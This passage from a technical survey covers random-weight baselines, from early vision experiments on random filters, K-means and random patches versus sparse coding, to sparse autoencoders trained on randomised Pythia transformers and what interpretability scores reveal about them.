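Architectures that did well with random weights also tended to do well after training. This suggested that researchers could choose an architecture with less computation by scoring many candidates with random weights and training only the best few. On both datasets, the three architectures that did best with random weights included the one that did best after training.

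Skipping the training saves a lot of time. For one representative architecture on NORB-mono, pre-training, training on labels and classification took 3.6 hours in total, while classification alone took 0.1 hours, which is 36 times faster. On CIFAR-10-mono the times were 28.1 hours and 1.0 hour, a 28-fold difference. The saving is likely to be smaller in practice, because results vary between random starts and each candidate architecture needs several of them. With five starts per candidate, compared with one training run, the saving falls to roughly six- or sevenfold. Picking the best random start doesn't help, because Saxe and colleagues note in the 2010 version that a set of random weights that scored unusually well didn't generally stay ahead after training.

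The team also tried the method on a two-layer network for CIFAR-10. Searching over the first layer's settings raised the trained accuracy from 70.6% with hand-chosen settings to 73.1%. Random weights were far less accurate than trained ones here, but the search can still work if their accuracies rank the candidate settings in roughly the right order.

Ten years later, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Multi-Objective Neural Architecture Search by Random-Weight Evaluation*, applied the same idea to modern deep networks. They froze every layer except the final classifier at random values, trained the classifier, and used its error rate to score each candidate network. Scoring took about ten seconds per candidate. A search of less than two hours on one graphics card found a network that had an error rate of 2.98% on CIFAR-10 once fully trained.

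Other researchers have dropped even the classifier and score an untrained network from its activations or gradients. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing scores of this kind don't consistently beat a simple count of the network's weights or of the arithmetic operations it performs. The paper proposes a new score that did better in its tests, but *CoRA-NAS* (2026) still describes the simple counts as the hard baseline. This criticism doesn't apply directly to a search that trains a classifier. But the 2011 paper doesn't compare its random-weight scores with a simple count either, such as the number of outputs, and the two examples above suggest that a count might have done quite well.

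### What the theorems leave unexplained

The theorems describe a unit that squares its responses, but the Caltech-101 networks took absolute values. A sum of absolute values doesn't separate by frequency, so neither the proof nor the exact result holds. In the four-pixel example, the absolute responses add up to about 5.7 for (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and to 6 for (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, although both are the same wave at different phases. The constant input gives 4, so the unit still responds more strongly to the wave in this case, but its response now depends on the phase. The theorems also leave out contrast normalisation, which made a large difference on Caltech-101.

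*A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction* (Wiatowski and Bölcskei, 2015) later extended part of the theory to networks with any number of layers, any filters, including random ones, and absolute value or tanh nonlinearities. Wiatowski and Bölcskei prove that features become more translation invariant with depth if the network pools, and that small distortions of certain kinds of image change the features only slightly. Their theory excludes max pooling and has no equivalent result for frequency selectivity. Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a network that outputs zero for every image is perfectly invariant.

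There is also a gap between knowing a unit's favourite input and knowing how well a classifier will do. Photographs aren't gratings, and Theorem 2.1 holds for trained filters as much as for random ones, so it can't predict the difference between them. Misiakiewicz and Mei (2021), in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, came at the problem from the other end and calculated how many labelled examples an architecture needs when its features stay fixed. Their images are rows of d pixels, each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is a sum of the same function applied to every patch of q neighbouring pixels. If that function is a polynomial of degree ℓ, the number of examples needed grows as follows:

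| Architecture | Examples needed | With d = 1,000, q = 10, ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | d^ℓ | 1,000,000,000 |
| Convolution | d·q^(ℓ−1) | 100,000 |
| Convolution, pooling over 10 positions | d·q^(ℓ−1)/10 | 10,000 |
| Convolution, pooling over the whole image | q^(ℓ−1) | 100 |

The last column leaves out constant factors, so only the ratios mean much. They show that an architecture can greatly reduce the number of labels needed without learning any filters, as long as the labels depend on small patches and not on where those patches are. However, random pixels are a poor model of photographs, and fixed features limit accuracy. On the full-colour CIFAR-10, the best fixed-feature methods of this type reached about 90% accuracy, when the best trained networks were at 99%.

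Random filters may also work because they discard little information. Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* that a layer of random filters followed by max pooling keeps enough information to rebuild its input approximately. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the input is a sparse sum of the layer's own filters. This is plausible for learned filters, which resemble pieces of photographs, but much less so for random ones.

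Many cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, also prefer gratings. Some studies have reported that untrained networks match V1 activity at least as well as trained ones do. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traces one such result to a choice of normalisation. Without the standard normalisation, the comparison mostly reflected how strongly each image drove the network overall, particularly for the untrained network. In a second dataset, with eight people, the untrained network never beat the trained one when the standard normalisation was used.

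The largest gap in this explanation is whether it holds for deeper networks. A second stage receives pooled feature maps instead of pixels, and a grating across those maps need not correspond to a grating in the image. Saxe and colleagues left open whether random and trained accuracy would still correlate in deeper networks. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested random filters in an eight-layer network on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They fixed the first few layers at random values and trained the rest on labels. Accuracy fell quickly with one and then two random layers, and was close to chance with three or more. Filters trained on quite different categories did better than random ones.

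They were cautious about interpreting this result because their network used ReLU where the Caltech-101 networks took the absolute value of a tanh, and its layers had different sizes. With three random layers, training failed to converge, so other settings might have given much better results. They also suggested that the trained networks had overfitted Caltech-101's few images, which would have made random filters look better by comparison.

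## K-means and random patches against sparse learning, 2011

*An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011) compared four learning algorithms in the same simple system, under varied settings. K-means, the simplest of the four, did best. Its features scored 97.2% on NORB, above both the random and the trained filters in the comparison by Saxe and colleagues. In a second paper that year, two of the three researchers replaced the learned features with patches copied at random from the training images, and accuracy hardly fell.

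### One system, four learners

The system first learns features from unlabelled images, in three steps:

1. Cut small square patches from random places in the images.
2. Normalise each patch by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Optionally, whiten the whole set of patches.
3. Run a learning algorithm on the patches. It produces a feature map, a function that turns any patch into K numbers.

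It then classifies labelled images, in three more:

4. Apply the feature map to patches at evenly spaced positions across the image.
5. Add up each feature over each quadrant of the image, which gives 4K numbers.
6. Train a linear support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, on these numbers.

A 6 × 6 patch of a CIFAR-10 colour image holds 108 numbers. The images are 32 pixels across, so with a patch at every possible position, the system encodes 729 patches per image. With 1,600 features, it passes 6,400 numbers per image to the classifier.

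Whitening transforms the patches so that their values are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually almost the same. If two neighbours each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the variance is 1.9 along the direction in which they brighten together and only 0.1 along the direction in which they differ. Distances between patches then depend mostly on broad changes in brightness, and edges, which are differences between neighbours, have little effect. After whitening, both directions have variance 1.

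Two of the four learners were neural networks. The sparse autoencoder had up to 1,600 hidden units for 108 inputs. It had the same basic design as today's SAEs, but its hidden units used a sigmoid, which maps each value to between 0 and 1 and never outputs exactly zero. A penalty kept each unit's average activity low. The sparse restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a probabilistic network, had the same kind of penalty and encoded patches with the same formula, but learned its weights differently.

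The other two were clustering methods. A Gaussian mixture describes the patches as draws from K bell-shaped clusters, and its features are the probabilities that a patch belongs to each. K-means sorts the patches into K groups and computes the average of each, called a centroid. It has nothing to tune except K, whereas the two networks needed a search over settings such as the target level of activity.

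### The triangle encoding

The usual way to encode a patch with K-means is to output 1 for the nearest centroid and 0 for the rest. Coates and colleagues call this the hard encoding, and they also tried a softer one, the "triangle" encoding:

f_k = max(0, μ − z_k)

Here z_k is the distance from the patch to centroid k, and μ is the average of z_k over all centroids. Each feature measures how much closer than average its centroid is to the patch.

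For example, if four centroids lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 6 from a patch, the average distance is 3 and the triangle encoding gives 2, 1, 0 and 0. The hard encoding gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, which doesn't show that the second centroid was also fairly close. The triangle encoding typically sets about half the features to zero, so it is only loosely sparse compared with the SAEs used on language models.

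### K-means wins, with the right encoder

The table shows test accuracy in percent. All rows use whitened 6 × 6 patches at every position, and 1,600 features unless the row lists a different number.

| Features | CIFAR-10 | NORB |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 73.4 | 96.9 |
| Sparse RBM | 72.4 | 96.2 |
| K-means, hard encoding | 68.6 | 96.9 |
| K-means, triangle encoding | 77.9 | 97.0 |
| K-means, triangle encoding, 4,000 features | 79.6 | 97.2 |

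Raw pixels score 37.3% on CIFAR-10. One layer of K-means features beat the best earlier result that Coates and colleagues list, 78.9% from a two-layer network. The Gaussian mixture is missing because it was too slow to train with more than 800 clusters. On NORB, all the methods score within about a point of each other, and Coates and colleagues credited most of the accuracy there to the design of the system.

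Settings other than the learning algorithm had large effects on CIFAR-10 accuracy. Moving the patches two pixels at a time instead of one lowered accuracy by 3 points or more, and moving them four at a time lowered it by at least 5. A sparse RBM with a step of two pixels did about as well as hard K-means with a step of one. Accuracy also rose for every algorithm as the number of features grew from 100 to 1,600. A learner that needs less computing time therefore has a practical advantage, because the time saved can go into more features and denser sampling.

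Whitening was essential for the clustering methods but made little consistent difference to the two networks. On whitened patches, the K-means centroids were sharp, localised edges, much like the autoencoder's weights. *Learning Feature Representations with K-means*, a later guide to the method, warns that K-means has several limitations and needs the right combination of other steps to work well.

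A fair comparison of the features learned by K-means and the autoencoder has to hold the encoder fixed. The two K-means rows with 1,600 features differ only in the encoder, yet they are 9.3 points apart on CIFAR-10. K-means beats the autoencoder by 4.5 points with the triangle encoding but loses by 4.8 with the hard encoding, so the table doesn't show that K-means learned better features.

### Separating the dictionary from the encoder

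Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, did this by training a dictionary with one method and encoding with another. Each dictionary had 1,600 columns, all of length one, in the space of whitened 6 × 6 colour patches. The main ways to fill it were:

- *Random weights*: each column is a vector of Gaussian random numbers.
- *Random patches*: each column is a patch copied from the training images.
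- *SAE* and *RBM*: the columns are the weights of a trained sparse autoencoder or sparse RBM, without its offsets.
- *Sparse coding*: the columns come from the usual alternating minimisation.
- *OMP-k*: this method resembles sparse coding, but orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm, picks at most k columns to rebuild each patch. OMP-1 uses a single column per patch and is close to K-means.

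Sparse coding and OMP can also serve as encoders for any of these dictionaries. The simplest encoder was the soft threshold, which gives two features for each column d_j:

max(0, d_j·x − α) and max(0, −d_j·x − α)

The first feature responds when the patch resembles the dictionary column, and the second when it resembles the column's negative. The threshold α is the same for every column. Without the negative features, this is a ReLU SAE encoder with weights copied from the dictionary and every offset equal to −α.

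The small dictionary from the introduction, with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), shows how the soft threshold differs from sparse coding. For the input (3, 4), sparse coding gave the coefficients 0, 0 and 4.5. A soft threshold with α = 0.5 gives 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The third value is the same, but the soft threshold computes each coefficient separately, so the first two stay large even though the third column already accounts for the input.

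The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, from cross-validation on the training images. Each figure is the best over several settings for that pair of dictionary and encoder. "Own encoder" means the encoder normally used with the dictionary. For the two random dictionaries, it means a soft threshold with α = 0.

| Dictionary | Own encoder | Soft threshold | Sparse coding | OMP-10 | OMP-1 |
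|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 70.5 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 68.6 | 65.8 |
| Random patches | 76.0 | 78.1 | 76.6 | 71.6 | 70.1 |
| RBM | 74.1 | 78.3 | 76.7 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| SAE | 74.8 | 76.7 | 76.5 | 71.5 | 68.8 |
| Sparse coding | 77.9 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 70.8 |
| OMP-1 | 71.4 | 78.9 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 71.4 |
| OMP-10 | 75.3 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 75.3 | 70.7 |

Sparse coding's lead in the first column came from its encoder. Each dictionary keeps its own encoder there, and sparse coding scores highest, 6.5 points ahead of OMP-1. When both dictionaries use the sparse coding encoder, OMP-1 is 0.2 points ahead.

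Apart from random weights, the dictionaries in the soft-threshold column differ by at most 2.7 points. Changing the encoder while keeping the same dictionary matters more, as accuracy with the OMP-1 dictionary ranges from 71.4% to 78.9%.

The sparse autoencoder did badly in this comparison. Random patches beat its weights with all five encoders, by 0.1 to 1.4 points. Its weights also scored 1.9 points higher when Coates and Ng replaced its learned encoder with a soft threshold.

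They then retrained the classifier for some of the best pairs on all the training images and scored it on the test set. Random patches with a soft threshold reached 79.1%, and sparse coding used as both dictionary and encoder reached 78.8%. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so each figure has a sampling error of about 0.4 points and the two are effectively tied. The best dictionary of this size, OMP-10 with a soft threshold, reached 80.1%. An OMP-1 dictionary with 6,000 columns reached 81.5%, a new record.

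The 1,600 columns contain 172,800 numbers, more than the linear classifier's 128,000 weights. So the researchers copied most of the system's numbers straight from the data, and they had to choose only α before training the classifier. On Caltech-101, by contrast, Jarrett and colleagues had randomised only a few thousand filter weights in front of a classifier with millions.

### Patches are random, but they are still data

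With a soft threshold, random weights score 4.9 points lower than random patches. Both dictionaries are random and neither is optimised, but they test different things. The random weights, drawn from a Gaussian, are a random-dictionary baseline, like an SAE decoder frozen at random directions. The patch dictionary is closer to a simple-method baseline. It learns from the data, though only by copying some of it, so its columns contain edges and colour contrasts about as often as the images do.

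Whitened patches have uncorrelated values with equal variance, and so do vectors of independent Gaussian numbers. The two dictionaries therefore differ very little in their averages and pairwise correlations, so the five-point gap must come mainly from finer structure, such as how several pixels line up along an edge. The Gaussian baseline still depends partly on the data, because the whitening step uses pixel correlations estimated from the training images. Without whitening, the baseline would probably have done worse.

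Coates and Ng's explanation is that a dictionary only has to cover the space of inputs roughly, so that any patch has a few columns near it. Random patches do this automatically, since regions with many patches get many columns. Gaussian vectors point in all directions equally, including ones that are rare in photographs. Coates and Ng expected learning to matter more for small dictionaries, where each column has to cover more of the space.

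In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021) found a wider gap in a much larger experiment. They used up to 60,000 random patches and a cruder encoder, which outputs 1 for the 40% of dictionary entries nearest to a patch and 0 for the rest. With a linear classifier, this reached 86.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but replacing the patches with Gaussian noise lowered it to 78.6%. AlexNet, a five-layer network trained entirely on labels, scores 89.1% in their tables. They concluded that copying patches from the data, which earlier papers had often treated as a minor detail, was the main reason such methods worked.

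### NORB, Caltech-101 and few labels

Coates and Ng repeated the comparison on a harder version of NORB, with shifted objects and cluttered backgrounds, and on Caltech-101, with 30 training images per category. The Caltech-101 inputs were SIFT descriptors of 128 numbers each instead of pixels, so "random patches" there means randomly chosen descriptors. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Dictionary | NORB, sparse coding encoder | NORB, soft threshold | Caltech-101, sparse coding encoder | Caltech-101, soft threshold |
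|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 93.8 | 93.1 | 67.2 | 66.6 |
| Random patches or descriptors | 95.0 | 93.6 | 72.6 | 64.3 |
| Sparse coding | 94.1 | 93.5 | 72.6 | 67.7 |
| OMP-1 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 71.9 | 63.2 |

On NORB, random patches with a sparse coding encoder gave the best result, above the 94.4% of a recent convolutional network. The soft threshold was 1.4 points worse with the same dictionary, but it took one hour to run, while the sparse coding system took more than seven hours on 40 processor cores. Random weights were only half a point behind random patches with the soft threshold, and ahead of OMP-1, so the five-point gap on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over to every dataset.

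On Caltech-101, sparse coding kept a clear advantage, but only as an encoder. When it was the encoder, a dictionary of randomly chosen descriptors matched the dictionary learned by sparse coding, at 72.6% accuracy. Every dictionary did worse with the soft threshold encoder, and random weights beat randomly chosen descriptors by 66.6% to 64.3%.

The fixed threshold caused part of the trouble. When Coates and Ng adjusted α for each input so that exactly 20 features were active, accuracy with the sparse coding dictionary rose from 67.7% to 70.1%. This adjustment is close to the TopK rule in today's SAEs. A fixed threshold probably suits SIFT descriptors badly because their entries are never negative, so any two descriptors point in broadly similar directions. A descriptor can then activate a large share of a dictionary made of other descriptors. Random weights avoid this problem because they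 have both signs.

Coates and Ng thought the rest of the gap came from the shortage of labels. To test this on other images, they trained the CIFAR-10 classifier on fewer and fewer labelled images, using the same OMP-1 dictionary for sparse coding and the soft threshold. The two encoders did equally well with many labels, but sparse coding did much better when there were few. On STL-10, which was built with many unlabelled images but only 100 labelled ones per category, sparse coding reached 59.0% and the soft threshold 54.9%. Triangle K-means had earlier reached 51.5% on STL-10, compared with 31.8% for raw pixels.

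The small example above suggests one reason. For an input that a single column explains, the soft threshold activates three features, and the classifier has to learn from labelled examples how they overlap. Sparse coding removes the overlap before the classifier is trained, but this helps little when there are thousands of labels per category.

### The soft threshold as one step of sparse coding

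The soft threshold's success is less mysterious than it looks. Denil (2012), in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, showed that it is the first step of a standard algorithm for sparse coding. Take the version of the problem in which coefficients can't be negative, and minimise

½||x − Dz||² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The algorithm, called proximal gradient descent, alternates between two moves. It adjusts z to reduce the squared error, then subtracts λ from every coefficient and sets any negative result to zero. If z starts at zero, the reconstruction is also zero, and a first move of size one takes z to Dᵀx, the list of products d_j·x. Subtracting λ and removing the negatives leaves

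z_j = max(0, d_j·x − λ)

which is the soft threshold. In the example with input (3, 4) and λ = 0.5, the first step gives 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The reconstruction from these is (5.2, 7.1), which overshoots the input badly. Later steps, if they are small enough, correct the overshoot and end at 0, 0 and 4.5.

The triangle encoding is closely related to the soft threshold. With squared distances and unit-length centroids, it equals twice a soft threshold whose α is the average of the products d_j·x for that patch.

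Denil then tested whether running the algorithm for longer would help. With a K-means dictionary on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, more steps didn't improve classification, and for two of the algorithms tested, many steps gave lower accuracy than one. This is partly because Denil had chosen λ to suit a single step. The one-step features also gave the best accuracy but the worst reconstruction. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues had seen the same mismatch between reconstruction and classification on handwritten digits.

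Denil also tried dictionaries of whitened patches and of noise, and found K-means uniformly better than either. The report gives no figures for this comparison, but in Coates and Ng's table, OMP-1 beats random patches by only 0.8 points with a soft threshold.

### Does sparsity itself help?

Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit (2011) reached what looked like the opposite conclusion in *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?* They separated sparsity during learning from sparsity during encoding. They used three banks of about 50 filters, one learned with a sparsity penalty, one designed by hand and one random. With each bank, they computed features by plain convolution and by sparse coding, then pooled and classified them in the same way. They tested on greyscale images from CIFAR-10 and on Caltech-101.

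Plain convolution did at least as well as sparse encoding with every filter bank, and strong sparsity lowered accuracy substantially. After pooling, the features were dense with either method. The main exception to convolution's advantage was strong Gaussian noise. With this noise added to the CIFAR-10 images, the best sparse encoding scored 63.5% and plain convolution 60.3%. With weak noise, convolution led by 69.4% to 68.7%. Sparse encoding also did worse when random lines were drawn across the image, because its few active features represented the lines, which stood out more than the object.

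According to Rigamonti and colleagues, sparsity did help during learning, because filters learned with a sparsity penalty beat random filters and, by a smaller margin, hand-designed ones. Whitening also mattered, since hand-designed filters without it did worse than whitened random filters.

Rigamonti and colleagues found that the dictionary mattered and sparse encoding didn't, while Coates and Ng found nearly the reverse. The disagreement about dictionaries is easier to explain. Rigamonti and colleagues compared learned filters with noise but never tried random patches, and noise also does worse than every learned dictionary in Coates and Ng's table. Rigamonti's filter banks were also small, and Coates and Ng expected learning to matter most in that case.

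To resolve the disagreement about encoding, the Swiss group ran Coates and Ng's published code. Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues (2014), in *On the Relevance of Sparsity for Image Classification*, confirmed that thresholding helped in that system, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.8% at α = 0 to 78.2% at α = 0.25. They then varied the way the code extracted features. Some of their results, again in percent, were:

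| Feature extraction | Filters | No threshold | Best threshold above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping patches, colour | 900, 6 × 6 | 75.3 | 77.5 |
| Overlapping patches, greyscale | 900, 6 × 6 | 70.1 | 74.7 |
| Separate patches, greyscale | 900, 6 × 6 | 46.9 | 46.8 |
| Overlapping patches, greyscale | 25, 11 × 11 | 54.4 | 53.3 |
| Convolution with the group's own filters | 25, 11 × 11 | 61.6 | 61.5 |

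Thresholding helped when the features were redundant. With 900 filters on greyscale patches of 36 pixels, there are 25 features for every pixel value, and overlapping patches describe each pixel many times. Removing weak responses reduces this redundancy. With 25 filters on patches of 121 pixels, there is little redundancy to remove, even if the patches overlap. Rigamonti and colleagues concluded that sparse encoding is worth the extra computation only where such redundancy exists. In colour images, for instance, the three channels are strongly correlated, and thresholding gave a small gain even when patches did not overlap.

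This makes both 2011 results believable, though neither settles whether sparsity is good in general. Both are also based on classification accuracy after pooling, which doesn't measure whether any single feature is meaningful to a person.

### The same separation in today's SAEs

Because an SAE's encoder and decoder are trained together, it is also hard to tell which of them is responsible for a good score. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) treats the SAE encoder as a restricted approximation to sparse coding, one whose output can differ from the best sparse code for the same dictionary.

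Researchers can also replace the encoder after training. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the decoder of a trained SAE, discards the encoder, and finds the coefficients with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that builds up a sparse code step by step. This tests the decoder separately from the encoder, and at many levels of sparsity without retraining.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a limit on the standard encoder, which applies one matrix and then a simple nonlinearity. If inputs with M dimensions are made from more than M features, and at least two of those features can be active at once, the encoder can't recover the active features exactly for every input, even when a good algorithm could. The matrix produces one number per feature, but those numbers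 can vary in only M independent ways, too few to separate all the possible combinations. The introduction gave a small example of this kind of error, in which an SAE encoded a mixture of two directions as a third.

On artificial data with a known dictionary, adding a hidden layer to the encoder improved the match between recovered and true features by nearly 10%. O'Neill and colleagues then trained three systems on activations from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, each with a dictionary of 16,896 directions. They computed auto-interpretability scores for 500 features from each system using F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. The median was about 0.6 for both the ordinary SAE and a form of sparse coding, and 0.83 for the encoder with the hidden layer.

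The result suggests that the encoder matters for interpretability scores as well as for classification. But each of the three systems learned its own dictionary, so the experiment doesn't isolate the encoder the way Coates and Ng's table does. O'Neill and colleagues mention an earlier study of a vision network in which K-means beat SAEs on measures of interpretability. Their GPT-2 test included neither K-means nor a dictionary of randomly chosen activations, the closest equivalent of the 2011 patches.

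## Sparse autoencoders trained on randomly initialised transformers

The vision studies of 2009 to 2011 replaced learned features with random ones. Early random baselines for SAEs instead trained the SAE on the activations of a randomised language model.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up each token in a table to get a vector called the token's embedding. A series of layers then adds to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the resulting vector into a score for every possible next token.

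### Two early controls

In 2023 researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs on a transformer with a single layer, whose MLP has 512 neurons. The SAE they studied most closely had 4,096 latents. As a control, they shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which keeps every number but destroys the arrangement, and trained another SAE on the shuffled model's activations. They compared the two sets of latents in three ways:

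- *Human ratings.* One of the researchers rated latents from 0 to 14 without knowing where they came from. The trained model's latents had a median of 12. The shuffled model's latents fell into two groups, one at 0 and one above 0 but still below the trained model's. Part of the rating asks whether a latent makes sensible next tokens more likely, and a shuffled model fails that part automatically.
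- *Output predictions.* Claude, Anthropic's language model, read a description of each latent and judged which tokens the latent would make more likely. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled one.
- *Activation predictions.* Claude used the description to predict how active the latent would be on new text. Here the *shuffled* model had the higher median score.

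The shuffled model did well on activation predictions because more of its latents respond to a single token, such as "span" or "file", which makes them easy to predict. Among the other latents, those from the trained model scored higher, and those from the shuffled model did about as well as ordinary neurons.

Heap and colleagues later cited this control as a case in which auto-interpretability scores distinguished random from trained transformers. This is true of the output predictions, but the activation predictions, which are much closer to the scores that most SAE papers now report, scored higher for the random model.

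Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used board games, where researchers can list in advance what a good SAE should find. They studied two eight-layer transformers, one trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves and the other on 16 million human chess games. Both models receive only lists of moves, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the position of the pieces from both models' activations.

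The list of things to find had 768 facts for chess (12 types of piece on 64 squares, such as "white knight on f3") and 128 for Othello. Karvonen and colleagues scored SAEs with F1, which combines precision, the share of a latent's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that it catches. They used it in two measures:

- *Coverage* finds the latent that best predicts each fact and averages the F1 scores over all the facts.
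- *Board reconstruction* keeps only latents that are right about some fact at least 95% of the time in 1,000 games. It then uses them to rebuild whole boards from 1,000 other games.

They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, all on the residual stream after the sixth layer. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
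|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The reconstruction scores are clearer evidence than coverage in Othello, because a useless latent can still have an F1 well above zero. Each Othello colour occupies roughly a quarter of the squares on average over a game. For a fact that is true a quarter of the time, a latent that is always active has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.4. Reconstruction scores have no such minimum, and they collapse when the network is random.

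Heap and colleagues suspect that the difference from their own results lies in the data. In language, a concept such as "serendipitous" appears rarely, so sparse structure tends to line up with meaning. Useful concepts in board games needn't be rare. (Their example is a knight fork, which is an odd choice because forks aren't common. A rook still on its starting square would be a better one.)

The choice of measure probably matters too. Which piece stands on the chess square f3 depends on the whole game so far, so a latent that tracks one token can't predict it well. The data explanation also doesn't account for why Anthropic's output predictions distinguished trained transformers from random ones on ordinary text.

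### Five versions of each Pythia model

Heap and colleagues first posted their paper in January 2025 as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. They presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations under its present title, which makes the metrics the subject instead of the SAEs and fits the evidence better.

They used Pythia, a family of open language models that come in many sizes, and whose developers also published the weights from before training began. The five models in the experiment have 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each:

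- **Trained**: the ordinary model.
- **Re-randomised including embeddings**: Gaussian random numbers replace every weight. Each matrix keeps the mean and variance that it had after training.
- **Re-randomised excluding embeddings**: the same, except that the embedding and unembedding matrices keep their trained values.
- **Step 0**: the model's actual weights at the start of training.
- **Noise control**: the trained model, but with fresh Gaussian noise in place of each token's embedding every time the token appears.

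The noise control should fail because its vectors carry no information about the words they stand for. A random network, by contrast, still gives the word "Tuesday" the same starting vector each time.

The SAEs were TopK with k = 32 and had 64 latents per residual stream dimension, or 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Each SAE trained on 100 million tokens of web text from RedPajama. The team trained one at every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

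To score an SAE, they picked 100 latents at random and ran Paulo and colleagues' pipeline on them. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the descriptions and made the predictions. The main results use fuzzing (the task with marked tokens), and detection gave similar results.

### Similar scores, especially in the largest model

On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. On the 70-million model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Scores rose with model size for every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues guess that the latents of a larger SAE are more specific and therefore easier to classify. In the three smallest models, all versions became harder to interpret in later layers, but the 1-billion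 model showed no such overall decline.

Reconstruction followed the same pattern, with explained variance broadly similar for the trained and randomised models and often far lower for the noise control. The two re-randomised versions resembled the trained model more closely than step 0 did, particularly in the total size of the latents' activations in larger models. Re-randomising preserves the scale of the trained weights, which can be quite different from their scale before training. A comparison with step 0 alone may therefore show a difference that comes partly from scale.

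One standard measure of an SAE is how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. This measure can't be used to compare random and trained models, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the replacement.

The team checked several other explanations. Results were similar when they trained SAEs on a billion tokens for the 70-million and 410-million models, and when they changed the number of latents and k on the 160-million model. On the 1-billion model, they tried a tiny SAE with two latents per dimension and k = 4. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, but its auto-interpretability scores were similar to those of the full-sized SAEs. The scores are still sensitive to some failures, since they dropped sharply in later layers when an SAE on the same model was trained on only a million tokens.

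The paper shows most of these comparisons as charts, but it also gives scores for individual latents in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, two drawn at random from each of eight layers. The next table averages these scores for four of the five versions. Its entropy columns measure how many different tokens activate a latent. Each average covers only eight latents, so small differences mean little.

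| Version | Fuzzing score, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The averages over all layers are 0.85 for the trained model, 0.87 for both re-randomised models and 0.49 for the noise control. In the later layers, the random models score higher than the trained model, as the shuffled model did in Anthropic's activation predictions.

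Some descriptions with high scores look plainly wrong. One latent in the fully re-randomised model has the description "Polite expressions of gratitude" and a score of 0.946, but in all five passages shown, it responds to the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "parcourez". Another has a description about the token "ol" and a score of 0.926, but its passages contain "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted". The scoring model may be relying on the marks always falling on the same fragment rather than on the description. If so, fuzzing partly measures how consistent a latent is, and a latent that always responds to one word fragment can score highly even when its description is wrong.

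### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues had expected the random models to produce simpler latents, and they looked for a measure that would show it. They took the passages that activate a latent most strongly and worked out how its activation divides among different tokens. If token i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

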